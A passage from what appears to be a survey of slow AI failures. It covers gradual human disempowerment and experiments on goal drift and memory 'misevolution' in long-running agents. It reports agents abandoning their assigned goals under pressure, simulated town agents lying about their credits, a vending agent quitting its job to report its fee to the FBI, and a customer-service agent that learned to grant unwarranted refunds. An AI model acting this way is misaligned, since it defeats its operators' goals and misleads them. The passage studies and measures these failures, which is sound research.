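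The company could undo all 13 changes, losing the good ones with the bad. If one change is to blame, the company could instead find it in at most four rounds by undoing half of the remaining candidates each round and checking whether the losses stop. But if the losses take a year to fade, four rounds take four years. Undoing a different change for each of 13 groups of customers would take one year, provided that each group is large enough to show a difference.

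Creating the timestamps in advance takes much less work. If the company gives each change to a random group of customers and records who received it, a late loss in one group points to one change. Long-term holdouts use this idea. For an agent with a memory, the equivalent record would show which stored notes the agent retrieved before each action, so that an investigator could trace a bad refund in week six to the exception in week one.

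### Replies to the objection

Wentworth writes as if the design loop either works or fails. Readers of his essay objected that feedback comes in degrees. The table of corrections supports their objection, since cutting the delay from 12 months to six raises the number of corrections from two to four and lowers the chance that a failure survives from 25% to 6%. Wentworth has answered that few problems fall between these extremes. He argues that ordinary commercial pressure already fixes whatever customers can see, and that a little more iteration will not fix the rest.

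They disagree about whether the developer learns anything about the real failure from each cycle. The 6% figure is based on an even chance that each repair succeeds. If the repairs only hide the symptoms, as with the refund notes, that chance is zero, and ten cycles are no more likely to fix the failure than two.

Another reply is that researchers can often turn a question with slow answers into one with quick answers. Researchers who want AI systems to report what they know, including things people cannot check, have built toy versions of the problem in which one person proposes a training method and others look for a case that breaks it. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into repeatable tests. The shop's simulated customers would serve the same purpose. Wentworth accepts much of this and considers making hidden problems visible one of the main approaches. Such tests help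 only with failures that someone has thought of or that have already happened.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Max Harms asks whether a very careful team could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and improve it step by step until it does so fully. Harms thinks the attempt would probably fail, while Wentworth is sure it would. Harms's rough estimates, which he offers only as thinking out loud, are a 25% chance that sudden jumps in ability would ruin the attempt, 50% for deception, and 70% for confusion about what the team is aiming for. Treating these risks as independent, he multiplies 0.75 by 0.5 by 0.3 and gets about an 11% chance of success.

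Wentworth and Harms then discuss whether early signs can stand in for what people care about. Harms compares the problem to teaching algebra, where a teacher cannot see understanding, but each harder test a student passes is some evidence of it. Wentworth replies that people who use an easy measure in place of a difficult one are usually wrong about how the two relate. He thinks it is a coin flip whether the measure will even move their beliefs in the right direction. He says that the fields that make progress anyway have some protection, such as customers who can recognise a bad product. Customers cannot provide that protection when a harm takes a year to show.

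Whether an early sign predicts a slow failure can be partly tested, because the outcome eventually arrives. In the shop, the share of retrieved notes that record a refund outside the policy would start to climb in the first week, long before the losses appeared in the accounts. The manager could compare this early sign, which statisticians call a *surrogate*, with the later losses. She would have to keep the surrogate out of the agent's training, or the agent might learn to file notes that look harmless. She would also have to wait for the losses at least once, and with a 12-month delay the agent could by then be serving four times as many customers.

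## Gradual disempowerment and the objections to it

The shop's manager can wait for the losses to appear in her accounts, but some harms might never appear in anyone's accounts. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that gradual disempowerment could be one of these harms. Thousands of organisations would each replace people with AI for sensible reasons of their own, and people could permanently lose influence without any AI system seizing power. This is a position paper, which defends a view, and most of the debate about it has also consisted of argument.

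### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, breaks the argument into six claims. The first is that large institutions, such as economies and governments, roughly serve human interests. They also wage wars and pollute rivers, but on the whole people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that two mechanisms keep institutions serving people. People control institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy. Institutions also serve people implicitly, because they need people to run. In a hospital under pressure to shorten stays, for example, patients can complain or vote for a party that promises a new health minister. A nurse can also protect a patient by refusing to send him home before he can stand, although no rule gives her that job. If an AI system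 takes over discharges, patients keep all their formal rights but lose this protection.

Kulveit and colleagues then argue that an institution serves people less well as it relies less on their labour and judgment. They also argue that AI will replace people in important roles, partly because it follows instructions more ruthlessly. The hospital's target never quite matched what patients wanted, and the nurses used to bend it. A system that meets the target exactly makes the mismatch matter more. A distorted economy can distort the government, and vice versa, so the losses may spread until people cannot win back their influence. Kulveit and colleagues regard that outcome as an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have achieved.

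No step in this chain requires an AI system to seek power or disobey anyone, but the loss of influence does have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes people having little influence from their also having no realistic way to regain it, and notes that dependence need not lead to either. For example, most people depend on water engineers without losing their say over the water company.

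*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the argument's starting assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If that assumption is too generous, remedies that rely on those institutions are also in doubt.

### The economy, culture and the state

A bakery makes the bread its customers want because they pay for it, and most of them pay out of wages. If AI does their jobs more cheaply, they have less to spend, and firms serve whoever still has money. Workers also lose the power to refuse work. Even those in charge may have fewer choices. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI advisers, after which the share price plummets because the advisers had the better strategy.

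Wages may fall as a share of income, but how far is uncertain, and the fall could be small. In the simulation in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share dips during automation and then recovers to a level that depends on how many new tasks appear for people to do.

The argument about culture is that AI could remove a check on harmful ideas. For most of history, an idea that left its followers idle or dead soon died out. Once AI does the work, a culture could ruin the people who hold it and still spread. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson disputes much of the broader argument but accepts this part.

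*Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that this loss would be harder to notice than the others. A worker knows when her wages fall, but culture shapes the preferences people use to judge culture, so someone who grew up with AI companions may sincerely say he prefers them.

Davidson replies that people with money will still decide what sells. He also expects people harmed by AI content to visibly lose status, which would lead others to copy people who are doing well. Defenders of the argument answer that whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. They point to anonymous social media accounts whose owners have little money but influence what billionaires believe.

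A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and people have always been able to refuse. Even dictators rely on others to carry out their orders, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, and AI systems loyal to a dictator could end that reliance.

### A state that needs fewer taxpayers

Government budgets offer the most concrete way to follow the argument. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, write a government's deficit before interest payments as

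*b* = *s*ᴇ − *τ*ʟ*s*ʟ − *τ*ᴋ(1 − *s*ʟ) − *τ*ᴄ(1 − *s*ᴇ) − other items.

Every term is a share of value added, which is roughly the economy's total output. Here *s*ᴇ is spending on public services, *s*ʟ is labour's share of income, and the *τ* terms are the tax rates on labour, capital and private consumption. If labour's share falls by one point and nothing else changes, the deficit rises by *τ*ʟ − *τ*ᴋ points. European countries mostly tax labour more heavily than capital, so automation widens their deficits unless spending on services falls as a share of the economy.

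Suppose a country's only taxes are 40% on wages and 20% on capital income. The table shows the country at four stages of automation. The numbers are invented, but the 12% output growth in the second stage matches the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues.

| Output | Labour's share of income | Tax revenue | Revenue as a share of output | Share of revenue that comes from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
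| 100 | 60% | 32 | 32% | 75% |
| 112 | 55% | 35 | 31% | 71% |
| 200 | 30% | 52 | 26% | 46% |
| 400 | 10% | 88 | 22% | 18% |

Government revenue rises at every stage. If public services grow in line with the economy, the budget goes from balance to a deficit of 10% of output. If services stay at their original size, the government has a large surplus. The deficit also depends on services in Bastani and colleagues' model of the 27 EU countries. It rises by nearly one percentage point of value added when services follow demand, and falls by 1.5 points when services stay fixed. They do not predict which course governments will take.

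The disempowerment argument applies to that choice. In the first stage, a general strike would cost the state at least three-quarters of its revenue. In the last stage, it might cost as little as 18%, if the machines run without workers. Voters could still demand better services, but they would have less to threaten the government with if it refused.

States funded by oil give some idea of what might follow. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state funded by taxes on AI capital with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which it describes as having little incentive to look after their people. It also says that most citizens of those countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway is a counterexample, because it was already a democracy when it became rich from oil and it remained one. Existing democracies might also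 remain democratic, though Norway still needed its citizens as workers and soldiers while the oil money came in.

Bastani and colleagues use real tax rates and national accounts from 2023, but they assume the amount of automation. Their model covers budgets and leaves out whether governments listen to citizens. Measurement therefore supports the first half of the case, that tax bases would shift if automation lowered labour's share, and provides little evidence about the political half.

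### How one loss speeds another

Companies that AI has made rich can pay for political campaigns, and voters accustomed to AI advisers may choose to give AI systems more authority. A government that no longer needs workers has less reason to protect their wages, which makes the companies richer still.

Losses from this kind of reinforcement can level off. Suppose that losing one unit of influence in one domain causes a further loss of *g* units elsewhere, which causes a loss of *g*², and so on. If *g* is below one, the total loss is 1/(1 − *g*) units, which is two when *g* is 0.5 and ten when *g* is 0.9. If *g* is one or more, the total has no limit. The argument therefore needs a *g* close to or above one. Kulveit and colleagues' case for reinforcement is qualitative and does not establish the value of *g*.

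Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Strikes, new laws or a change in public opinion would lower *g* and could make it negative, in which case each loss would lead to a partial recovery.

Researchers have begun to formalize such loops. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person's reliance on an AI adviser as a quantity that can grow with use. Mathematicians can then try to determine, under stated assumptions, whether an AI that only gives advice is safe. The answer for real people would still depend on how fast their reliance grows.

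### Why each step passes its own test

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes gradual disempowerment as the accumulation of many local, often rational decisions to delegate. Suppose that 100 public agencies are each deciding whether to hand their casework to AI. Delegating raises an agency's own performance by 5 points, but it also lowers every agency's performance by 0.1 points because it leaves fewer trained officials to hire. An agency that delegates alone is 4.9 points better off. If all 100 delegate, each gains 5 points but loses 10, so all of them end up 5 points worse off.

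A randomised trial would not detect this harm, because it falls equally on the control group, a problem statisticians call interference. If 50 agencies delegate and 50 do not, the shortage of officials lowers both groups' results by 5 points, and the delegating agencies still come out exactly 5 points ahead. The trial correctly measures the advantage of delegating while others do the same.

The agencies could discover the problem by comparing themselves with others that hire from a separate pool of officials. Testing the whole argument this way would require a second, similar country that has no AI and does not trade with the first, compete with it or import its culture, and no such country exists. Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds, which may allow rough comparisons, but they also differ in almost everything else that affects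 how much influence citizens have.

Moon and Boudreaux propose a way to track the sum of such steps in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (RAND, 2026). Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement settles a matter, and it is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. They suggest recording how these coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

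A simple example is a committee of five officials that decides by majority. Any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens when copies of one AI system, which always vote alike, replace the officials one at a time.

| Seats held by AI | Minimal decisive coalitions | Coalitions of people only | Fewest separate decision-makers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
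| 0 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each replacement changes one of the committee's five seats. An auditor who checked the committee's decisions after each replacement might find them as good as before, or better. After the third, the two remaining officials cannot change any outcome, even together. Moon and Boudreaux identify this as the end state of the process, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything.

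Counting seats can also mislead because AI can shape which choices reach people. Moon and Boudreaux list this *agenda control* as a separate way to lose influence. If all five officials are human but an AI system picks which three of forty options they see, a count of votes would still match the first row of the table.

### Owners and their advisers

Davidson's main objection is that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income from capital goes to its human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages heavily. AI advisers could also invest people's money for them. He expects this to concentrate power, since few people own much capital, but he does not see why everyone would lose out.

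Defenders reply that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. Someone who loses her savings can live on her wages, but if no one will pay for her work, the same loss could leave her with nothing. They add that legal title can outlast real control. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the name of a king who has almost no say over it. But English kings lost much of their power by force, which weakens the example because it resembles an open takeover more than a slow drift. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688.

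Davidson also doubts that the powerful could lose control without noticing. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If developers solve alignment, these people could have truthful AI assistants to warn them, and because they deal with each other repeatedly, they could learn to cooperate. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He presents these as rough notes from a couple of days' work.

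Much of this dispute depends on what "aligned" means. A commenter on the Alignment Forum page for *Gradual disempowerment* doubts that the failure could happen if developers could match each system to their intentions at little extra cost. Defenders answer that it could, if "aligned" means only that a system does what its developer wants. A government's AI might serve the institution and leave elected officials to approve its decisions without real power. If it served the president personally, the result would be a dictatorship. Either way, citizens would lose influence even though the system did what its developer intended.

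Davidson built the strongest version of the argument he could and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of firms selling products based on their models. Customers gradually come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks, so the firms stop investing in truthfulness. People who want honest assistants can still buy them, but their share of the economy shrinks. He questions whether systems would stay slightly misaligned for so long, since people would have millions of very fast AI researchers working on the problem.

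Even if Davidson is right that a few people would keep their power, the result would still be a slow failure for most of humanity, who would lose theirs. Citizens could look for many of the same early signs whether or not a few people keep power.

### Competition, resistance and earlier automation

The argument assumes that organisations that keep people in charge lose to those that do not. Davidson doubts that the pressure is that strong, because governments can regulate companies and few countries or companies lead the field. He also expects to learn more as the problem develops, which suggests leaving most of the work until later. This applies the case for iterative deployment to a whole society, and both fail if the evidence arrives after people have lost the means to act on it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a chain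 in which people's slowness leads to more delegation, their skills decay, and resistance becomes harder. This is also an argument without measurements.

Jedlička objects that the scenarios treat people as onlookers. He cites the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the striking Hollywood writers who demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. He suggests that workers who lose their jobs to AI may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were, because many of them are highly skilled. He concedes that the direct effects of the early revolts were often short-lived, and the looms stayed in use. He reads Kulveit and colleagues as expecting AI-enhanced security forces to keep any revolt in check. His examples show that people resist, but not that they would win against a state that does not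 need them.

The most natural objection is that ordinary people in industrial countries gained influence during earlier periods of automation. Some of that influence may have come from the threat they posed to rulers. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites research by Aidt and Jensen which found that extensions of the vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938 were correlated with signs that revolution was likely. On this account, rulers granted the vote because the public would not trust a promise that could later be withdrawn. The evidence is only correlational, and it is consistent with both the objection and the concern about disempowerment. Machines did not prevent people from gaining power, but people gained it while factories and armies still needed them. If AI creates enough new tasks that only people can do, the earlier pattern could continue.

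The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argues that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could even be good. Aristocrats lost influence in the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret it. But they lost it to other people, whereas machines may not have interests that matter. Davidson also thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be far better than having humans keep them. 80,000 Hours grants that some such futures could resemble a utopia, but worries about a handover that happens by accident and that few people would endorse.

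### What would count for or against it

The argument is hard to refute in its present form. According to the argument, early adopters will do well and harm will show only later, so good results now are consistent with it being true or false. It also includes no date by which the harm should appear. If culture changes people's preferences, even their satisfaction is little evidence against the argument. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page asks for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for the narrower case of armed forces.

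Kulveit complains in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that readers tend to debate the economics and avoid discussing the state and culture. One reason may be that the most data is about the economy. Economists already track jobs and wages, including those of young workers in occupations exposed to AI. There is less data on other areas, though *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment patterns in real conversations with chatbots.

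Several people have proposed indicators. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public website that collects measures of AI's role in the economy, culture and social life. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a combined measure of how much power different groups have over AI, which would track concentration of power more closely than a loss of influence by everyone. Boudreaux, in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), connects the RAND model to the question of how people would know they were losing their agency.

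*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed measures fail to separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If AI drafts 80% of a town council's documents, the councillors may have more time to make decisions, or they may have stopped reading what they sign. A useful measure would show whether they can still get a different result when they want one.

The observations below would be more direct evidence for or against the argument. Most require years of records, so someone has to start collecting them before the changes happen.

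| Where to look | Evidence for the argument | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| State budgets | Governments whose revenue shifts away from wages respond less to voters than similar governments whose revenue does not | Governments stay responsive after the shift, as Norway's did |
| Wages | Labour's share of income falls and stays down after automation slows | The share recovers as new tasks appear |
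| Strikes and protests | They win less in heavily automated sectors than they used to | They still win concessions, or lead to laws that slow adoption |
| Reversal | Organisations try to return decisions to people and cannot | People take over again within days |
| Culture | People come to accept changes that they earlier said they would regret | Tastes change in ways that people had said they would accept |

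The last row is meant to deal with culture's effect on preferences. Researchers would ask people now which changes they would count as a loss, then compare the answers with their later behaviour. A mismatch would not be conclusive, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. An agency could do this by switching off its AI system for one day each quarter and counting the cases its staff complete. If they complete 90% of the normal number in the first year and 50% in the third, the agency is losing the ability to return to human decision-making, even if every decision the system has made was correct. Running the drill in a random half of its offices would also show whether regular practice preserves staff skills.

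## Laboratory experiments on goal drift in long-running agents

Although researchers can't rerun a society to see whether AI changes who has influence over it, they can run a single agent many times and measure whether it still pursues its original goal. An agent shows *goal drift* when its behaviour moves away from its given goal during a run. The shop's agent drifted when it went from following the refund policy to paying anyone who mentioned a lawyer.

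### A simulated fund manager

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first, set one goal, such as keeping the emissions of the portfolio's companies low. Each step represented a quarter of a year, in which the agent received new prices and money and could trade. The low-emission stocks were not the profitable ones, so each purchase showed which goal the agent was following.

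The researchers then pressured the agent with emails from clients complaining about poor returns and news reports praising rivals who put profit first, but no message told it to change its goal. If it bought the wrong stocks anyway, it received articles praising the new strategy. Appeals to the agent's helpfulness, such as a plea on behalf of pension funds, worked better than blunt demands.

The drift score measures how much worse an agent does under pressure than in a calm run. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into the right stocks in the calm run and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged 20 such pairs, counting a pair as zero if the agent did better under pressure. With a plain prompt, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions.

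In a harder version, the agent was told to make money first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and to return to the emissions goal once the firm reached a set size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though it sometimes failed to sell old ones. The other models also drifted more by keeping old holdings than by buying the wrong stocks.

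The agent may have drifted because the original instruction was so far back in the transcript, more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words) after 64 steps. To test this, the researchers replaced the money-making phase with filler of the same length, and drift mostly fell far below its earlier level. They then restored the phase but replaced everything the agent had written or done in it with random strings, and drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. They concluded that drift comes mainly from *pattern-matching*, in which a model continues whatever behaviour appears in its transcript.

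The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because an agent that copies nonsense cannot use its trading tools and so gets the highest drift score whether or not its goal has changed. Most correlations between this test and the original were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

### Drift inherited from another model

The test was already too easy for the best model of early 2025. A follow-up, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran newer models through the same simulation with a simpler score for each step:

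drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) ÷ total budget.

An agent scores 0 if all its money is in the right stocks and 1 if all of it is in the wrong ones. An agent that puts its new $40 into the right stocks but keeps $60 in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × (40 − 60)/100 = 0.6. The score covers only the current step, so an agent that later moves all its money into the right stocks scores 0 again.

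Seven newer model versions from four companies each managed the fund under pressure in ten runs of 30 steps. Apart from small fluctuations, none drifted. The researchers then had the newer models continue for ten steps from the transcript of a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and took it further. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it.

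| Test | Models that consistently followed the system prompt |
|---|---|
| 30 steps under pressure from a fresh start | All seven newer versions |
| Continuing GPT-4o mini's drifted run under pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| Continuing its run after a 16-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) |
| Continuing its run after a 32-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |
| Goal reversed partway through the model's own run | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, both Gemini versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) |
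| User openly contradicts the system prompt | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |

Only GPT-5.1 held up in every test. How well a model followed its system prompt when that prompt was openly contradicted did not predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B ranked just behind the two OpenAI models at this, but was among the worst at resisting drift when it continued a transcript it had not written.

If the shop's supplier replaces the model in a running agent but keeps the transcript, the new model may continue giving refunds as the old one did, even if it passed every test from a fresh start. It is unclear how often this would happen, because all ten repeats of the pressure test used the history from one GPT-4o mini run.

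The effect also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation, in which the agent decides the order in which emergency room patients are treated, and most models recovered there after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first, while the pressure was to treat the sickest first, so an agent that drifted was arguably behaving better than one that obeyed. The score measures whether an agent follows its instructions, not whether anyone is harmed.

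### Fifteen days in five towns

The simulated towns of Akkil and colleagues ran for 15 days, longer than the fund manager's short runs. The agents received live news and weather and kept diaries and records of their relationships. Emergence AI, the company behind the towns, has an interest in showing that short tests are not enough. It ran each town "several times" but did not give the number, so every comparison below is still between single published runs.

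| Model | Alive on day 15 in its own town | Rule-breaking actions, own town | Rule-breaking actions, mixed town | Confirmed deceptions, own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 4 |

Agents died when they ran out of energy or when the others voted to remove them. The GPT-5-mini agents rarely broke rules, but they did not cooperate or vote, and all of them died. Three agents survived in the mixed town, where two agents running on Gemini committed 216 of the 237 violations.

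The Claude town would have passed a test that counted only crimes, but it had the most confirmed lies. Agents announced that they had no credits left and begged for more while the town's ledger showed that they still had some. The researchers used an AI classifier to find possible deceptions, then checked each one against the records. In the mixed town, the classifier flagged 28 deceptions and the records confirmed 12. Some of the false alarms were true reports of another agent's theft or arson.

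These towns show large differences between models, but they are weaker evidence of slow failure. Violations in the Gemini town accumulated at a nearly constant rate from the first days. In the mixed town they rose quickly and then levelled off, perhaps because the agents restrained one another or because most of them had died. Akkil and colleagues describe no curve that starts low and climbs later, as the curve of a slow failure would.

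### Runs that collapse

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) studied a simpler job over a longer run. Their company, Andon Labs, gave agents a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged them $2 a day. The agents had to order stock by email, refill the machine and set prices. Nine models made five runs each, most of which took five to ten hours of real time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run, it sold nothing. It assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, and its attempts to restock failed. It then declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Other models made the same mistake about deliveries and rarely recovered, although waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Abandoning the job for a dispute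 with the authorities is much closer to goal drift than misreading a delivery date, which is a failure of skill.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, interprets these results as high variance rather than smooth decay. Most of an agent's runs can be profitable while one in five collapses, so a manager who watched the average would miss the problem.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. Their correlation of 0.17 rests on nine model averages, so the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75. Doubling GPT-4o mini's memory was a more direct and informative test. The model did worse, so lack of space was probably not why sales stopped.

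These scores are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Andon Labs has since extended the simulation to a full year and added a version in which several agents compete. The company also worked on Project Vend, in which an AI agent ran a real shop.

### Losing the goal or losing its object

An agent can stop pursuing its goal, or it can keep the goal but apply it to the wrong thing. In the shop, an agent might forget the refund policy, or it might remember that it may refund only damaged goods but confuse the damaged order with another one. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, calls the first failure *commitment drift* and the second *binding drift*. Arjmandi argues that commitment drift should be repaired by storing the plan outside the model and enforcing it with ordinary code, and binding drift by showing the goal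 next to the objects it concerns.

One experiment used agents that play puzzle games with unstated rules. With the stored plan in place, the agents never abandoned their plan. Without the stored plan, they abandoned it at every step that could be scored, and their binding errors stayed at zero.

The distinction is useful, but the experiment does little to confirm it. To score an agent without a stored plan, the software worked out the plan the full system would have made but did not show it to the agent. The agent was unlikely to follow a plan it had not seen, so the jump in abandonment partly results from how abandonment was measured. The code prevented binding errors in every version. Arjmandi, an independent researcher, used one game and three runs per version for the main result, and his agents completed no level in 52 runs.

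*The Horizon Gap* points to another way an agent can lose its goal. Agent software often *compacts* a long history, replacing it with a summary when it exceeds the model's context limit. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent will not see that instruction at any later step.

### Projections presented as percentages

In all the experiments so far, a real model chose the actions in a simulated world. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulated the agents' decline as well. It reports that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% in systems that drift, that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and that three remedies together reduce it by 81.5%. These figures are projections from 847 simulated workflows, with correctness labels that the simulation also generated. Rath calls them projections, but his tables include p-values and look like results from working systems.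 The p-values show only that the simulation produces the difference reliably, not that any real agent behaves this way.

### Training on short runs

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the length of training runs makes AI agents less likely to learn the long-term goals needed to take over the world. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task and receives a reward for the result. Shah agrees that badly chosen rewards could easily teach a model to deceive. But he expects the training runs to last "a week or a month at most", so a model would naturally learn to do whatever raises its score by the end of the run. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, gives the present limit as a week in his summary.

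This is a good reason not to expect today's training to produce patient schemers by default. It applies less to goal drift, since the agents that copied GPT-4o mini's purchases needed no plan to do so. Short training runs could even cause slow failures, because losses that appear in the shop's accounts months later would never affect the agent's reward.

Shah accepts that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, though he does not expect it by default. None of the experiments above varied the length of the training tasks, so they cannot show whether it does. Researchers could train one copy of a model on one-hour tasks and another on one-day tasks, then offer both a choice between a small reward now and a larger one several days later. If his account is right, neither copy should plan much further ahead than the length of its training tasks.

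### Tests of remedies

The simplest remedy is to state the goal more clearly. Arike and colleagues told agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the competing one. This nearly eliminated drift when agents faced only pressure, but it was not enough when they had to return to the assigned goal after pursuing a temporary one. Menon and colleagues found that spelling out how to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, made GPT-5-mini reliable after it took over a drifted run, but helped most other models slightly or not at all. Some apparent drift may therefore be confusion about what the instructions require.

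Both studies changed the instructions at the start of a run. Arjmandi's system restated each active goal at every turn. When he removed this reminder and kept the stored plan, drift stayed at zero. This is weak evidence about the effect of reminders, because there was no drift for them to reduce.

A second agent can also supervise the first. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a supervisor that quickly decides at each step whether to intervene and reasons at length only when it does. On seven sets of search questions, the supervisor raised the score by 1.84 points before training and by 6.66 points after training, when it intervened about once per task. In a team of five agents, the untrained supervisor made results worse, while the trained one improved them by 5.34 points.

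The supervisor learned from the final answer to each question, which the researchers could mark immediately. In the shop, the harm from a bad refund appears months later, so the supervisor would have no comparable feedback to learn from. The kind of drift also differs. In the search tasks it was wasted effort, such as looking up the same film four times, and a supervisor that catches repeated searches might not notice a refund that looks reasonable on its own.

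Akkil and colleagues recommend building limits into the software around the agent. For example, the shop's payment system could reject any refund without a matching return, regardless of the agent's notes. Such a limit blocks the harms that someone foresaw, but it does not stop the agent from drifting.

### From 30 steps to several months

Thirty steps of the fund simulation cover seven and a half years of trading, and a simulated year of vending can take only hours to run. But the length of simulated time matters little if drift depends on what has accumulated in the agent's transcript. A customer service agent might take 30 steps in a single morning.

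The number of runs also limits what can be concluded when no drift is observed. If a model did not drift in ten runs of 30 steps, the rule from the earlier calculation gives an upper limit of 26% on the chance of drift in one such run. If the hazard is constant, the limit rises to 95% for a run of 300 steps, which is ten days' work at 30 steps a day. The true risk may be close to zero, but ten short runs are too few to establish that.

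The 15-day town experiments could not show failures that start in the third month, and two of them provide less than 15 days of evidence because all their agents died. The fund manager did not carry notes from one task to the next, so its results could not show harm from stored experience.

Menon and colleagues' takeover test supports starting short tests from the records of long-running agents, since ten steps from a drifted transcript revealed what thirty steps from a fresh start had not. A company that tries this should also give some copies of the model a clean history of the same length with the same customers. Otherwise it could not tell whether any drift came from the content of the old records or only from their length.

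## Laboratory experiments on memory and continual learning

A fresh start removed any bad habits that the fund manager had copied from its transcript, but an agent with a memory can keep its habits. Researchers have studied this by testing an agent before and after it learns from its own experience.

### The learning loop

An agent of this kind acts, receives feedback, distils the result into a short lesson and stores it. When a similar task arrives, it retrieves the closest lessons and acts again, and the result becomes the next lesson. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write each pass through the loop as

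θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

Here θ is everything about the agent that can change, which includes its model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which the system carries out its steps). τ is the agent's trajectory on the latest task, r is the feedback, and f is the rule that turns experience into changes to θ. Designers usually choose f to raise the agent's score on its tasks. Shao and colleagues use the word *misevolution* for harmful changes that arise from the loop itself, without an attacker.

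If only an agent's memory changes, its weights stay the same, so deleting the notes restores the original agent. Continual learning changes the weights. Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can precisely undo a weight change, whereas anyone with access can edit or delete text in a memory. A developer can restore a saved copy of the old weights, but the model then also loses everything useful it has learned since.

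### A refund that became a habit

Shao and colleagues reproduced a failure very similar to the shop's. Their agent, running on Qwen2.5-72B, handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service and stored its experiences. Every ten rounds, they gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 50, but by round 60 its safety had collapsed. The logs showed that between those rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then associated refunds with high ratings.

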